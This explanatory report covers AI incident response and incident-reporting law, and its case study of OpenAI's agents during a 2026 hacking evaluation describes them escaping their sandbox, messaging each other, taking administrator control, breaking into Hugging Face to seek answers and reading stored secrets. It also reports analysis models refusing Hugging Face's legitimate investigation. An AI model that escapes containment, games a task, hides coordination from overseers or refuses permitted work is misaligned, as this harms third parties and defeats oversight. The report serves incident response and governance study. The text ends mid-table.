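Security teams have long had procedures for containing and investigating incidents. Nelson and colleagues divide the work into detecting, responding and recovering, and recommend what each should achieve. Unlike earlier editions, their guide doesn't explain how to carry out each task, because the details change too often and differ too much between organisations.

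The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS Open, released its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* in 2025. According to the security firm RockCyber, the framework keeps NIST's stages and adapts each one to AI systems. It includes playbooks, which are step-by-step plans for particular incidents. In an online reading list, kkmookhey names five: poisoned training data, malicious instructions in prompts, false memories planted in an agent, poisoned documents in the collection an agent searches, and abuse of credentials.

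All five are attacks, so none covers the kettle refund, where nobody meant any harm. In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) has a wider definition that includes unintentional harm to people or property. Having a response plan at all may be unusual. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) observes that most organisations have a policy on using AI, but far fewer have decided what to do if someone compromises one of their AI tools.

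### Rating the severity

Nelson and colleagues advise responders to confirm that a reported incident is real, then estimate its severity and urgency. They warn against handling incidents in order of arrival. Responders can instead prioritise them by factors such as the importance of the affected system, the effect on operations and data, how far the incident has progressed, and whether the organisation can recover.

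If all ten of the day's refunds on orders older than 30 days are wrong and average £40, the kettle problem costs the shop an estimated £400 a day, or about £17 an hour. A thief with a stolen token could take £12,000 in ten minutes, so the shop should deal with the thief first, even if the bookkeeper reported the kettle problem earlier.

AI incidents are easy to underestimate because the first report often describes a single output. Microsoft warns that a gap in a safety filter can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a reviewer sees the first. Nelson and colleagues call estimating an incident's magnitude one of the hardest parts of the response. If responders examine only the system they already know about, the incident may continue on others. For example, a shop investigating one agent might have a second that answers emails and reads the same returns policy.

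The rating also affects who joins the response. An on-call engineer can probably disable a tool, but may not have the authority to close customer service for a weekend. The shop needs to decide in advance who has that authority.

### Saving evidence before changing anything

Containment can destroy evidence. If an engineer rewrites the agent's instructions at 15:10 and the shop keeps no old versions, nobody can later show which instructions the agent had at 15:00. The shop should save whatever its audit log doesn't already hold, including the agent's stored memories, and ask the model provider to preserve its own copies before they expire.

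Nelson and colleagues recommend recording the responders' actions too. Otherwise, an investigator might mistake an engineer's test refund for one of the agent's. Not every incident needs a formal chain of custody, which documents everyone who has handled the evidence, but the shop has good reason to keep one because it plans to claim from its insurer.

The more severe the incident, the less time the shop has for this. Ten minutes of copying would cost less than £3 in kettle refunds, so it should copy first. In the thief's case, it should revoke the token first and then save what remains.

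### Choosing what to switch off

In-Q-Tel warns that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks. It recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment, saying what to do with the system in the meantime. The shop has five main choices:

| Measure | What it stops | What it breaks | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go back to the previous prompt or model | Faults introduced by the latest change | Improvements made in the same change | The fault is older, or the provider has withdrawn the model |
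| Disable one tool | Actions through that tool | The service that needs it, such as refunds | The agent can do the same harm with another tool |
| Revoke credentials | Use of the account, even by a program the shop no longer controls | Everything else that shares the login | A token works until it expires, or an intruder has other credentials |
| Switch to another model | Faults specific to one model | Prompts and tests designed for the old model | The cause is in the policy, the tools or the stored data |
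| Stop the service | New actions by the agent | Everything the agent was doing correctly | Something the agent started is still running elsewhere |

Going back to the previous model won't help with the kettles if the agent has misread the policy since its first day. It also won't remove a false memory, because the older model would read the same memory. Another model might understand the policy, but the shop would first have to run its sample conversations to check that the new model didn't make worse mistakes.

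Stopping the agent would prevent further wrong refunds, but staff would have to take over its 2,000 conversations a day. At five minutes each, that is 167 hours of work, or about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Disabling only the refund tool would leave staff under seven hours' work a day, and blocking the tool only for orders older than 30 days would leave about 20 minutes.

The shop can choose the least disruptive measure because it knows which refunds are likely to be wrong. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that organisations that can't tell how far an incident extends may suspend far more than necessary. It therefore recommends judging AI systems partly by how well operators can observe and contain them.

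A block inside the shop's own program also works only while the shop controls that program. An intruder who has taken it over could remove the block, but cancelling the login at the payment company would still work.

Responders sometimes delay containment to watch an intruder and gather evidence. Nelson and colleagues advise discussing this with lawyers first, since the intruder may gain more access during the delay. They also suggest deciding how long each containment measure should last, from a few hours for an emergency workaround to two weeks for a temporary one. Without an end date, a measure might continue after it is no longer needed, for example if staff are still checking late refunds a year after engineers fixed the agent.

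### Repairing the fault and telling people

Engineers can't confirm a repair by rerunning one failed conversation, because the model's replies vary, but Microsoft says the priorities of containment, open communication and learning still apply. Nelson and colleagues also want investigators to look for underlying causes. For example, a shop might never have tested its agent on a late return.

The repair may then involve rewording the policy, correcting the email agent and adding late returns to the tests. Before the agent works unsupervised again, Maya could check its decisions on late returns for two weeks. About 140 correct decisions in a row would suggest an error rate below roughly 2%.

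Throughout the response, the organisation has to communicate with several groups. Nelson and colleagues distinguish coordination among responders, formal notification of affected people and regulators, public statements, and voluntary sharing with other organisations. Some laws set deadlines for telling the authorities. Their guide also recommends giving outsiders a way to report problems, including when they believe one of the organisation's systems is attacking them. The postmortem follows recovery.

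### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 tested these procedures at two companies. OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. The agents worked in a closed environment without direct internet access. Some looked for the answers instead of solving the exercises. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they expected to find solutions. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards, was also involved.

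The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, and times are in UTC.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents at OpenAI begin leaving each other messages on an internal software server |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run, which they allow to continue |
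| 4–6 July | The server fails. Responders find that agents had administrator control, and rebuild it |
| 7–8 July | Hacking evaluations resume, and agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers and spread through its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts a new investigation |
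| 20 July | OpenAI learns from Hugging Face that both are investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

### The warnings before July

OpenAI's monitoring detected the suspicious traffic on 27 June. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server to exchange messages. The staff on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary, and two weeks later agents were running commands at Hugging Face. OpenAI doesn't give the staff's reasons, but they may have thought signs of hacking were normal in an exercise meant to elicit it.

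The response on 5 July was more thorough. OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the server software's maker the next day. But the incident response leaders didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. The repair closed the known holes, but the agents were still inclined to look for others. Agents reached the internet again within 47 hours of the rebuilt server's return. Nelson and colleagues describe this danger, that an incident can continue when responders take too narrow a view of its extent.

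Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted some of the warning signs could, in hindsight, have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI's later diagnosis covers the tasks and the model's training as well as the server. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The company had also trained the research model to be persistent, and had accidentally rewarded it for getting around obstacles in unintended ways.

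### What Hugging Face's alerts caught

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model sorts the company's security alerts and that a combination of signals exposed the intrusion. According to SANS, a security training organisation, each early probe on its own fell below the threshold for escalation. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes a similar explanation from Hugging Face: "The successful path was hidden inside the noise."

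Combining signals can reduce false alarms. Suppose four kinds of odd event each occur in 5% of ordinary hours. An alert for just one kind would go off about 36 times in a 30-day month, and staff would soon ignore it. If the four are independent, all of them will occur in the same hour by chance only about once in 18 years. Real events are rarely independent, since one faulty update can cause several, but the combination is still much stronger evidence than any single event.

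The weekend probably delayed the response too. The first commands ran on a Saturday, and in under 13 hours the agents went from one server process to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. Hugging Face disclosed the incident the following Thursday, saying only that it had detected it "earlier this week". The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that alerts had taken longer to reach someone at weekends.

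### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

Hugging Face contained the intrusion by closing the vulnerability, removing the agents' access, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing credentials. It then had to work out what the agents had done. Constellation Research reports that the reconstruction covered 17,600 actions, grouped into 6,280 clusters, and that the agents first took over outside infrastructure, then used it to enter Hugging Face.

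The company had its own AI agents use the log to build a timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from misleading activity. It estimates that this took hours instead of days. The work was harder than one would expect from the number of records because the log, according to SANS, also contained the attacking agents' monologues and exercise code that resembled malware.

The first models Hugging Face tried refused to help because it had sent them real attack commands, and their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Tom's Hardware identifies the models as Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before they need one.

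Even with faster analysis, Hugging Face revised its first account of the incident. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company first reported access to limited internal datasets and credentials, then added findings about customer content in its technical account of 27 July. It later corrected the length of the campaign, the description of the datasets and the role of outside parties. Dubach considers the cautious first notice appropriate given what the company knew at the time.

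OpenAI's account changed as well. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the more capable model "pre-release". A week later it said that the model was a research prototype it had never planned to release.

### Two investigations of the same incident

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI had not yet connected the intrusion with its own agents. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a conference talk by OpenAI, dates OpenAI's inquiry to 16 July.

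The alert that led to the discovery came at 12:03 on 19 July. It concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, a separate activity that had not contributed to the Hugging Face intrusion. Responders began to stop the evaluations at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and created a new administrator account.

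The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had collected, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. In its own evidence, it had also found the name of OpenAI's server and the same outside storage account. Nine days after agents first ran commands at Hugging Face, the companies realised they were investigating the same incident.

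OpenAI then used nearly every measure in the table of containment choices. It blocked ExploitGym, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, cut network access and eventually removed the software server from that research environment. It accepted that the new controls would slow its research. By 23 July it had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down. Six days later it found and shut down another copy of a model from that family, which shows why stopping a model everywhere requires an accurate list of where it runs.

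### Would the normal safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could do at full strength. It believes that those it uses in products would have flagged the behaviour, and it supports this with tests carried out after the incident:

- Its filters for dangerous hacking requests would have flagged the models' responses in ExploitGym.
- A second model that reviews risky tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.
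- With the instructions and software from its coding product, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the exercise could fall to less than 1% of its previous level.

These are OpenAI's own judgements about an incident it already understood, and it calls the second and third results preliminary. The first is the least informative, because a filter that flags hacking would also flag an agent solving the exercise properly. The second is more relevant, but OpenAI doesn't report how often the reviewer raises false alarms. The alert on 27 June also shows that detection alone was not enough.

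The gap in OpenAI's monitoring is clearer than the effect of closing it. OpenAI already monitored models' written reasoning, but mainly when staff used models for coding, and much less in research runs. It had based its monitoring more on how people used a model than on what the model could access. The shop would make a similar mistake if it turned off monitoring while testing a new agent that had a working payment key.

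Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated part of the incident for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only events from 7 to 13 July. The decision of 27 June and the response on 19 July fall outside that period, so the public depends largely on OpenAI's account of both.

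Neither company controlled the evidence on public websites. In September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* used that evidence to describe behaviour that the companies had not reported, such as agents ignoring a warning from Hugging Face.

### What the two companies changed

Hugging Face closed the vulnerability, tightened the rules on what may run on its clusters, and improved its alerts at weekends. OpenAI's changes are broader, and several were still in progress when it published its report:

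- **Isolation:** It is restricting outbound connections from research systems and requires risky code to run inside separate virtual machines.
- **Monitoring:** It has extended checks on models' written reasoning to training and evaluation runs for its most advanced models, and is adding decoys that reveal an intruder who touches them.
- **Stopping runs:** It is building a way to halt evaluations across the company by type of task or agent, and to end them automatically if nobody answers an alert.
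- **Authority:** It is writing down which behaviour staff must escalate and who may pause work, isolate systems or approve their return.

Axios reports that OpenAI also delayed its next model, Astra, while it reviewed its safety practices. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models, too, had hacked real systems during testing.

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most severe alerts, if staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, it expects them to pause the activity. If the same rule had applied to a different monitor's alert on 19 July, the evaluations would have stopped by about 13:03, before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43.

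The rule might have made less difference on 27 June, when staff knew that the activity was real and which evaluation had caused it, but still decided to let it run. The planned list of behaviours that require escalation addresses that decision more directly. It includes unauthorised communication between agents, which the responders had already seen that day.

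## What must be logged and reported by law?

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in to European regulators and the public, according to Bastians and Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026). Laws requiring such reports are recent. Most cover either the developers of the largest models or a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, and some had not taken effect by December 2026.

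### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, reserves most of its logging and incident rules for systems it classes as high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, credit scoring or law enforcement (Annex III). Others are high-risk because they are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and toys (Annex I).

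The rules for these systems were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to its preamble, the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. A system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, but one meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

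Suppose a supermarket chain uses a software company's system to score job applications and reject the weakest. The software company is the provider and the supermarket chain is the deployer. If the system first goes on sale in 2028, the rules below will cover it.

### What the logs must contain

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act (online copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu) first requires that a high-risk system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, help the provider monitor it after sale, and help the deployer monitor it in use.

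The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Those logs must include when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. For the hiring system, the provider must determine which events are relevant. Article 12 also does not require logs to be tamper-evident.

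If the hiring system scores applicants from one ethnic group unfairly, a log of applications and scores may not show it, because nobody recorded ethnicity. The Digital Omnibus allows providers to use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, but only if other data isn't enough. They must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias or the data's retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

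*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary event logs don't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI systems make consequential decisions together. Many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight, which a record of inputs and outputs won't show. This is a demanding reading, since Article 12 doesn't mention such interactions. But logging the time of each approval would at least reveal a recruiter who confirmed rejections too fast to have read them.

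### How long companies must keep them

The EU AI Act requires providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26(6)) of high-risk AI systems to keep the logs those systems generate, but only the logs under their control. If a supermarket uses a hiring system that runs on the software company's servers, the supermarket may hold very few logs.

The retention period for logs must suit the system's purpose and last at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. Six months can be too short for an investigation. If a system begins to reject applicants unfairly on 1 January and no one notices until 1 October, a company that kept logs for exactly six months will have lost those from January to March, including the ones that might show what changed.

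Employment law may require more. California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. A federal rule requires most larger US employers to keep job applications and similar records for one year, and longer if someone files a discrimination charge. A supermarket in California must therefore already keep data from its hiring system, although the AI Act's retention duties do not yet apply to a supermarket in France.

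### Monitoring after sale

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and the provider uses it to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. This monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks.

The provider has to write a monitoring plan. The Commission was going to impose a standard template for these plans, but the Digital Omnibus replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. This lets providers adapt their plans to their products, but it also makes the plans harder to compare, since two companies selling similar hiring systems may measure different things.

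As a deployer, the supermarket must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions under Article 26(5). If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

### Reporting serious incidents

The Act defines a serious incident as a failure that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Unlawful discrimination by the hiring system could qualify under the third.

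*AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, an older legal commentary, criticises the threshold for "serious" as vague. The vagueness matters most when harm is spread over many people, such as hundreds of unfair rejections that each look like an ordinary mistake.

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report an incident as soon as it establishes that the AI system caused it, or probably did. The usual deadline is 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. This falls to ten days for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure. The two-day deadline also applies to a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach that harms people in several EU countries. A discriminatory hiring system sold across Europe could qualify. A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts may send an incomplete report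 first.

After reporting, the provider must investigate and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. It doesn't need their permission, but retraining the hiring model first and telling them a week later would break the rule. In the meantime, the supermarket can protect applicants by ignoring the scores, which leaves the system unchanged.

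Reports normally go to the market surveillance authority, a national regulator, in the country where the incident occurred. That authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. If the same company developed both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on, reports usually go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models.

### Does Article 73 apply yet?

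The Digital Omnibus postponed the part of the Act that contains Articles 12, 19 and 26. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, so they kept their original application date of 2 August 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives that date, and *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, from the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, treats both articles as applying since then to AI in products such as medical devices.

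However, the EU also postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. A provider could argue that, until those rules apply, it has no high-risk system and therefore nothing to report. The exemption for older systems supports this argument, because it covers everything in the Act except the banned practices, and so covers Article 73. It is therefore doubtful that regulators could enforce Article 73 against many companies before December 2027.

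The Commission also missed the Act's deadline of 2 August 2025 for official guidance, and did not publish a draft for consultation until that September. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reports as an early warning system that should let authorities spot harmful patterns. *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* (2025), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, adds that the draft covers how these reporting duties fit with those under other EU laws.

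### Incidents involving the largest models

Separately, Article 55 has since August 2025 required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, to track, document and report serious incidents. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines* notes that the Omnibus did not change this duty or the date when the AI Office's enforcement powers begin, 2 August 2026.

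The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show its compliance another way. The code adds a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The company must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, submit a final report within 60 days of the resolution, and keep its records for at least five years. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* dates the official form for these reports to 4 November 2025.

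The code's time limits start when a company becomes aware that its model was involved. OpenAI's agents ran commands at Hugging Face on 11 July 2026, but OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its agents until 20 July. If the five-day limit applied, it would have run from that day and expired on 25 July.

Bastians and Herbosch conclude that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, and that the cases raise the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from tests. One reason for doubt is that the Act excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If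 this exclusion covered research prototypes like the main model in the Hugging Face incident, companies would have no duty to report incidents involving some of their most capable systems.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, or have begun to. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. There are four kinds:

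- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour

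If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

These definitions are narrow enough that the Hugging Face break-in may not have been reportable in California. Nobody died or was hurt, and the damage was probably far below $1 billion, so deception is the only remaining ground for reporting it. OpenAI's agents got around its controls during a test, but the test was meant to measure hacking, not the evasion of OpenAI's own security. A lawyer could argue either side of whether this was deception, but one arguing that it was reportable would also have to show that the behaviour increased catastrophic risk.

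Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. Later amendments brought it close to California's law, but its deadline for reporting incidents is shorter. From 1 January 2027, developers of the largest models must report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. A company covered by both laws will probably have to meet New York's deadline.

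### The deadlines compared

The table includes the EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, because it covers ordinary businesses as well as AI developers.

| Law or code | Who reports to whom | Incident | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system to a national authority or the AI Office | Disruption of critical infrastructure, or widespread infringement | 2 days from awareness |
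| | | Death | 10 days |
| | | Other serious incidents | 15 days |
| EU code of practice | Provider of a model with systemic risk to the AI Office | Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days from awareness of the model's involvement |
| | | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| | | Death | 10 days |
| | | Other serious harm | 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer to the Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery |
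| | Frontier developer to an appropriate authority | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developer to the Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from determining that it occurred |
| GDPR | Any organisation in charge of personal data to a data protection authority | Personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours from awareness |

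The public can't yet tell how many reports these laws produce. California's emergency office must publish an anonymised summary each year, starting on 1 January 2027. Article 73 requires national authorities to notify the Commission of every serious incident, but it doesn't require anyone to publish a count.

The Commission itself may not have complete information. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) described the Commission's request for more information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The questions included how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission would have had little reason to ask if the companies' reports had already covered all of this.

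### Standards for logging

Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. Harmonised standards are European standards that the EU has requested and listed in its Official Journal. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act unless a regulator shows otherwise.

The most relevant project is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging. It describes what logging software should be able to do and how to structure the records, and companies are meant to use it together with their risk management. In 2025 it became a draft international standard, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote. European standards bodies have been working on adopting it, but publication by ISO alone would not create the legal presumption.

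ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is broader and sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Outside auditors can certify that a company follows it. Under one of its controls, the organisation should keep event logs at least while a system is in use, but the organisation decides what to put in them. A certificate is therefore evidence that the supermarket's supplier has a logging process, but gives little indication of whether its logs could reveal an unfair rejection.

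### Why the refund agent escapes most of this

The refund agent is an AI system under the Act, since the European Commission applies the same definitions to agents as to other AI. The Act can apply to a shop based outside the EU if its customers include people in the EU. The shop rents its model, but it built the agent and runs it under its own name, so in law it is probably both the agent's provider and its deployer.

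None of this makes the agent high-risk, because deciding refunds isn't on the list in Annex III. The shop must make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system, a duty that has applied to new chatbots since August 2026. The Act doesn't require the shop to log the agent's decisions, keep the conversations or report the mistaken kettle refunds. Most AI systems have no such duties either. While preparing the Act, the Commission expected about 85% of AI systems to have no obligations at all.

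Other laws still apply. Tax rules require the shop to keep records of its refunds, though not of the agent's reasons for them. If the agent sent one customer's address and order history to another customer, the shop might have to report a data breach within 72 hours. If the shop also used the agent to judge whether customers could afford to pay in instalments, the agent would probably become high-risk. Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists credit scoring and recruitment among the Annex III uses.

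The shop may want detailed logs anyway, to support an insurance claim or find a fault. But under the GDPR, it can't keep personal data for longer than its purpose requires, so a shop with no legal duty to store conversations needs another good reason to do so.

### When a court orders a company to keep deleted chats

In 2025 a US court required OpenAI to keep records that it had promised users it would delete. The New York Times had sued the company for copyright infringement and wanted evidence that ChatGPT reproduced its articles. OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days of a user deleting it. The newspaper argued that this could destroy evidence, since people who used ChatGPT to get around its paywall might delete their chats.

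On 13 May, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those that users had asked it to erase. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments, but a district judge upheld it in June. The order covered the free and standard paid versions of ChatGPT, as well as businesses using OpenAI's API, unless they had an agreement that OpenAI would store nothing. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September, but it still had to preserve the logs it had already saved.

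A shop whose agent used one of these models could have been affected without being involved in the lawsuit. If it had told customers that their messages would be deleted after 30 days, it could have deleted its own copies on time while OpenAI had to keep others. A shop would be safer promising to delete only its own records and telling customers that a court may require a supplier to keep its copies.

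The EU's AI Office now has a similar power under the Digital Omnibus. It can order companies under its supervision to retain any data it considers necessary to check their compliance. This could include ChatGPT's logs, because OpenAI develops both the product and the model behind it.

### No required rate of detection

None of these laws specifies what share of failures a company must detect. Suppose two companies sell hiring systems, and 1% of each system's rejections are discriminatory. The first company reviews 20 rejections a month and the second reviews 500. Even if reviewers recognise every discriminatory rejection they read, the first company has only an 18% chance of finding at least one in a given month, while the second has a 99% chance. Both could have a written monitoring plan, complete logs and a perfect record of meeting deadlines.

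A regulator could decide that 20 reviews are too few, since Article 72 requires active and systematic monitoring, but the Act doesn't specify a number. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their method for identifying critical safety incidents and to follow it, but it also doesn't set a standard for how well the method must work.

Because the time limits start with awareness or discovery, the company that looks harder for incidents will also have more to report. In the example, the second company would probably report in the first month, and the first might have nothing to report for half a year. A reader who compared only the number of reports would think the first company's system was safer.

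Uuk describes an open letter in which The Future Society and other groups warn that the most demanding duties on providers of advanced models depend on the companies' own declarations. The groups urge the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

Incident reports could show how long failures went unnoticed. The draft form in the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) has separate fields for when the incident happened, when it was detected and when the company realised it had to report it. If the final form keeps these fields, regulators could calculate how long each reported incident took to detect, but they would have no data on failures that nobody noticed.

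## What do deliberately introduced faults reveal?

When engineers cause a failure on purpose, they know exactly when it began and can measure how long the monitors take to notice it.

Many engineers call this resilience testing chaos engineering. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) gives the example of Netflix's Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down servers at random to confirm that the rest of the system can start new ones. Engineers who test the live system don't have to build a realistic copy of it. Amazon and Microsoft have also adopted the practice, according to *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (2025), which describes AI agents that plan and run such tests themselves.

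### One test on the refund agent

Suppose the payment company pays a customer, but its confirmation never reaches the shop. The shop's engineers could test for this in six steps:

1. They write down what normal behaviour looks like. Each order gets at most one refund, and confirmations usually arrive within two seconds.
2. They predict the effect of the fault. If a confirmation goes missing, the refund tool should ask the payment company whether it has paid before trying again, and an engineer should get an alert within 15 minutes.
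3. They limit the possible damage. They create 20 test orders of £1 in employees' names, apply the fault only to those, and agree who will stop the test if a real customer's refund fails.
4. They inject the fault. A small program between the shop and the payment company lets every test payment go through but discards the first confirmation for each order.
5. They watch for alerts and count the payments in the payment company's own records.
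6. They remove the fault and time how long the system takes to return to normal.

Suppose a shop tests its AI refund agent by withholding the first payment confirmation for each of 20 £1 refunds. The shop predicts that each customer will be paid only once and that an alert will go off. If the refund tool simply retries when no confirmation arrives, the payment company will pay each refund twice. Every second attempt succeeds, so an alert that requires three failures in a row won't go off, and the agent will report 20 successful refunds. The test would show that both predictions were wrong, at a cost of £20 in duplicate payments.

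AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, part of Amazon's advice on building agents, recommends running fault-injection experiments at least monthly and writing down beforehand which fallback should start, how much degradation is acceptable and how long recovery may take. Without these criteria, a team can easily decide afterwards that whatever happened was acceptable.

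### Preventing a second payment

The usual fix is an idempotency key, a unique label that the shop attaches to each refund. If the payment company receives the same key twice, it returns the first result instead of paying again.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested this and other safeguards by interrupting an agent's software while it wrote alerts, tickets and case records to a test database. A separate log recorded the changes the database actually made. In 200 tests with crashes or repeated requests, each of three simpler set-ups duplicated a change in 117 tests, while the set-up with every safeguard never did. In 100 tests with late or missing replies, the counts were 66 and 0.

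The key prevents a duplicate payment, but with the key alone, the shop can't know whether the first payment went through. Xu switched off the step that checks the database after a crash and left the other safeguards on. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 tests where the crash came just after the change, the software could not determine whether the change had happened.

With the full set of safeguards, the system handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest set-up. It also did not mark an action as finished until it had saved evidence of it, so when Xu made the saving fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. In a shop with an equally strict audit log, a full disk could stop refunds.

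Xu replayed 96 stored model replies instead of calling a live model, so the results concern the software around the agent. A live agent might make the key ineffective by requesting the refund again as if it were new, because the second request would get a different key.

### Faults particular to AI

Lost replies and crashes affect any software. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) injects seven kinds of fault into agents' tools, including partial responses, out-of-date context and contradictory evidence. It tests wrong but plausible tool output separately, because that raises no ordinary error. The shop could try several faults of this sort:

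| Fault | How to introduce it | What to check |
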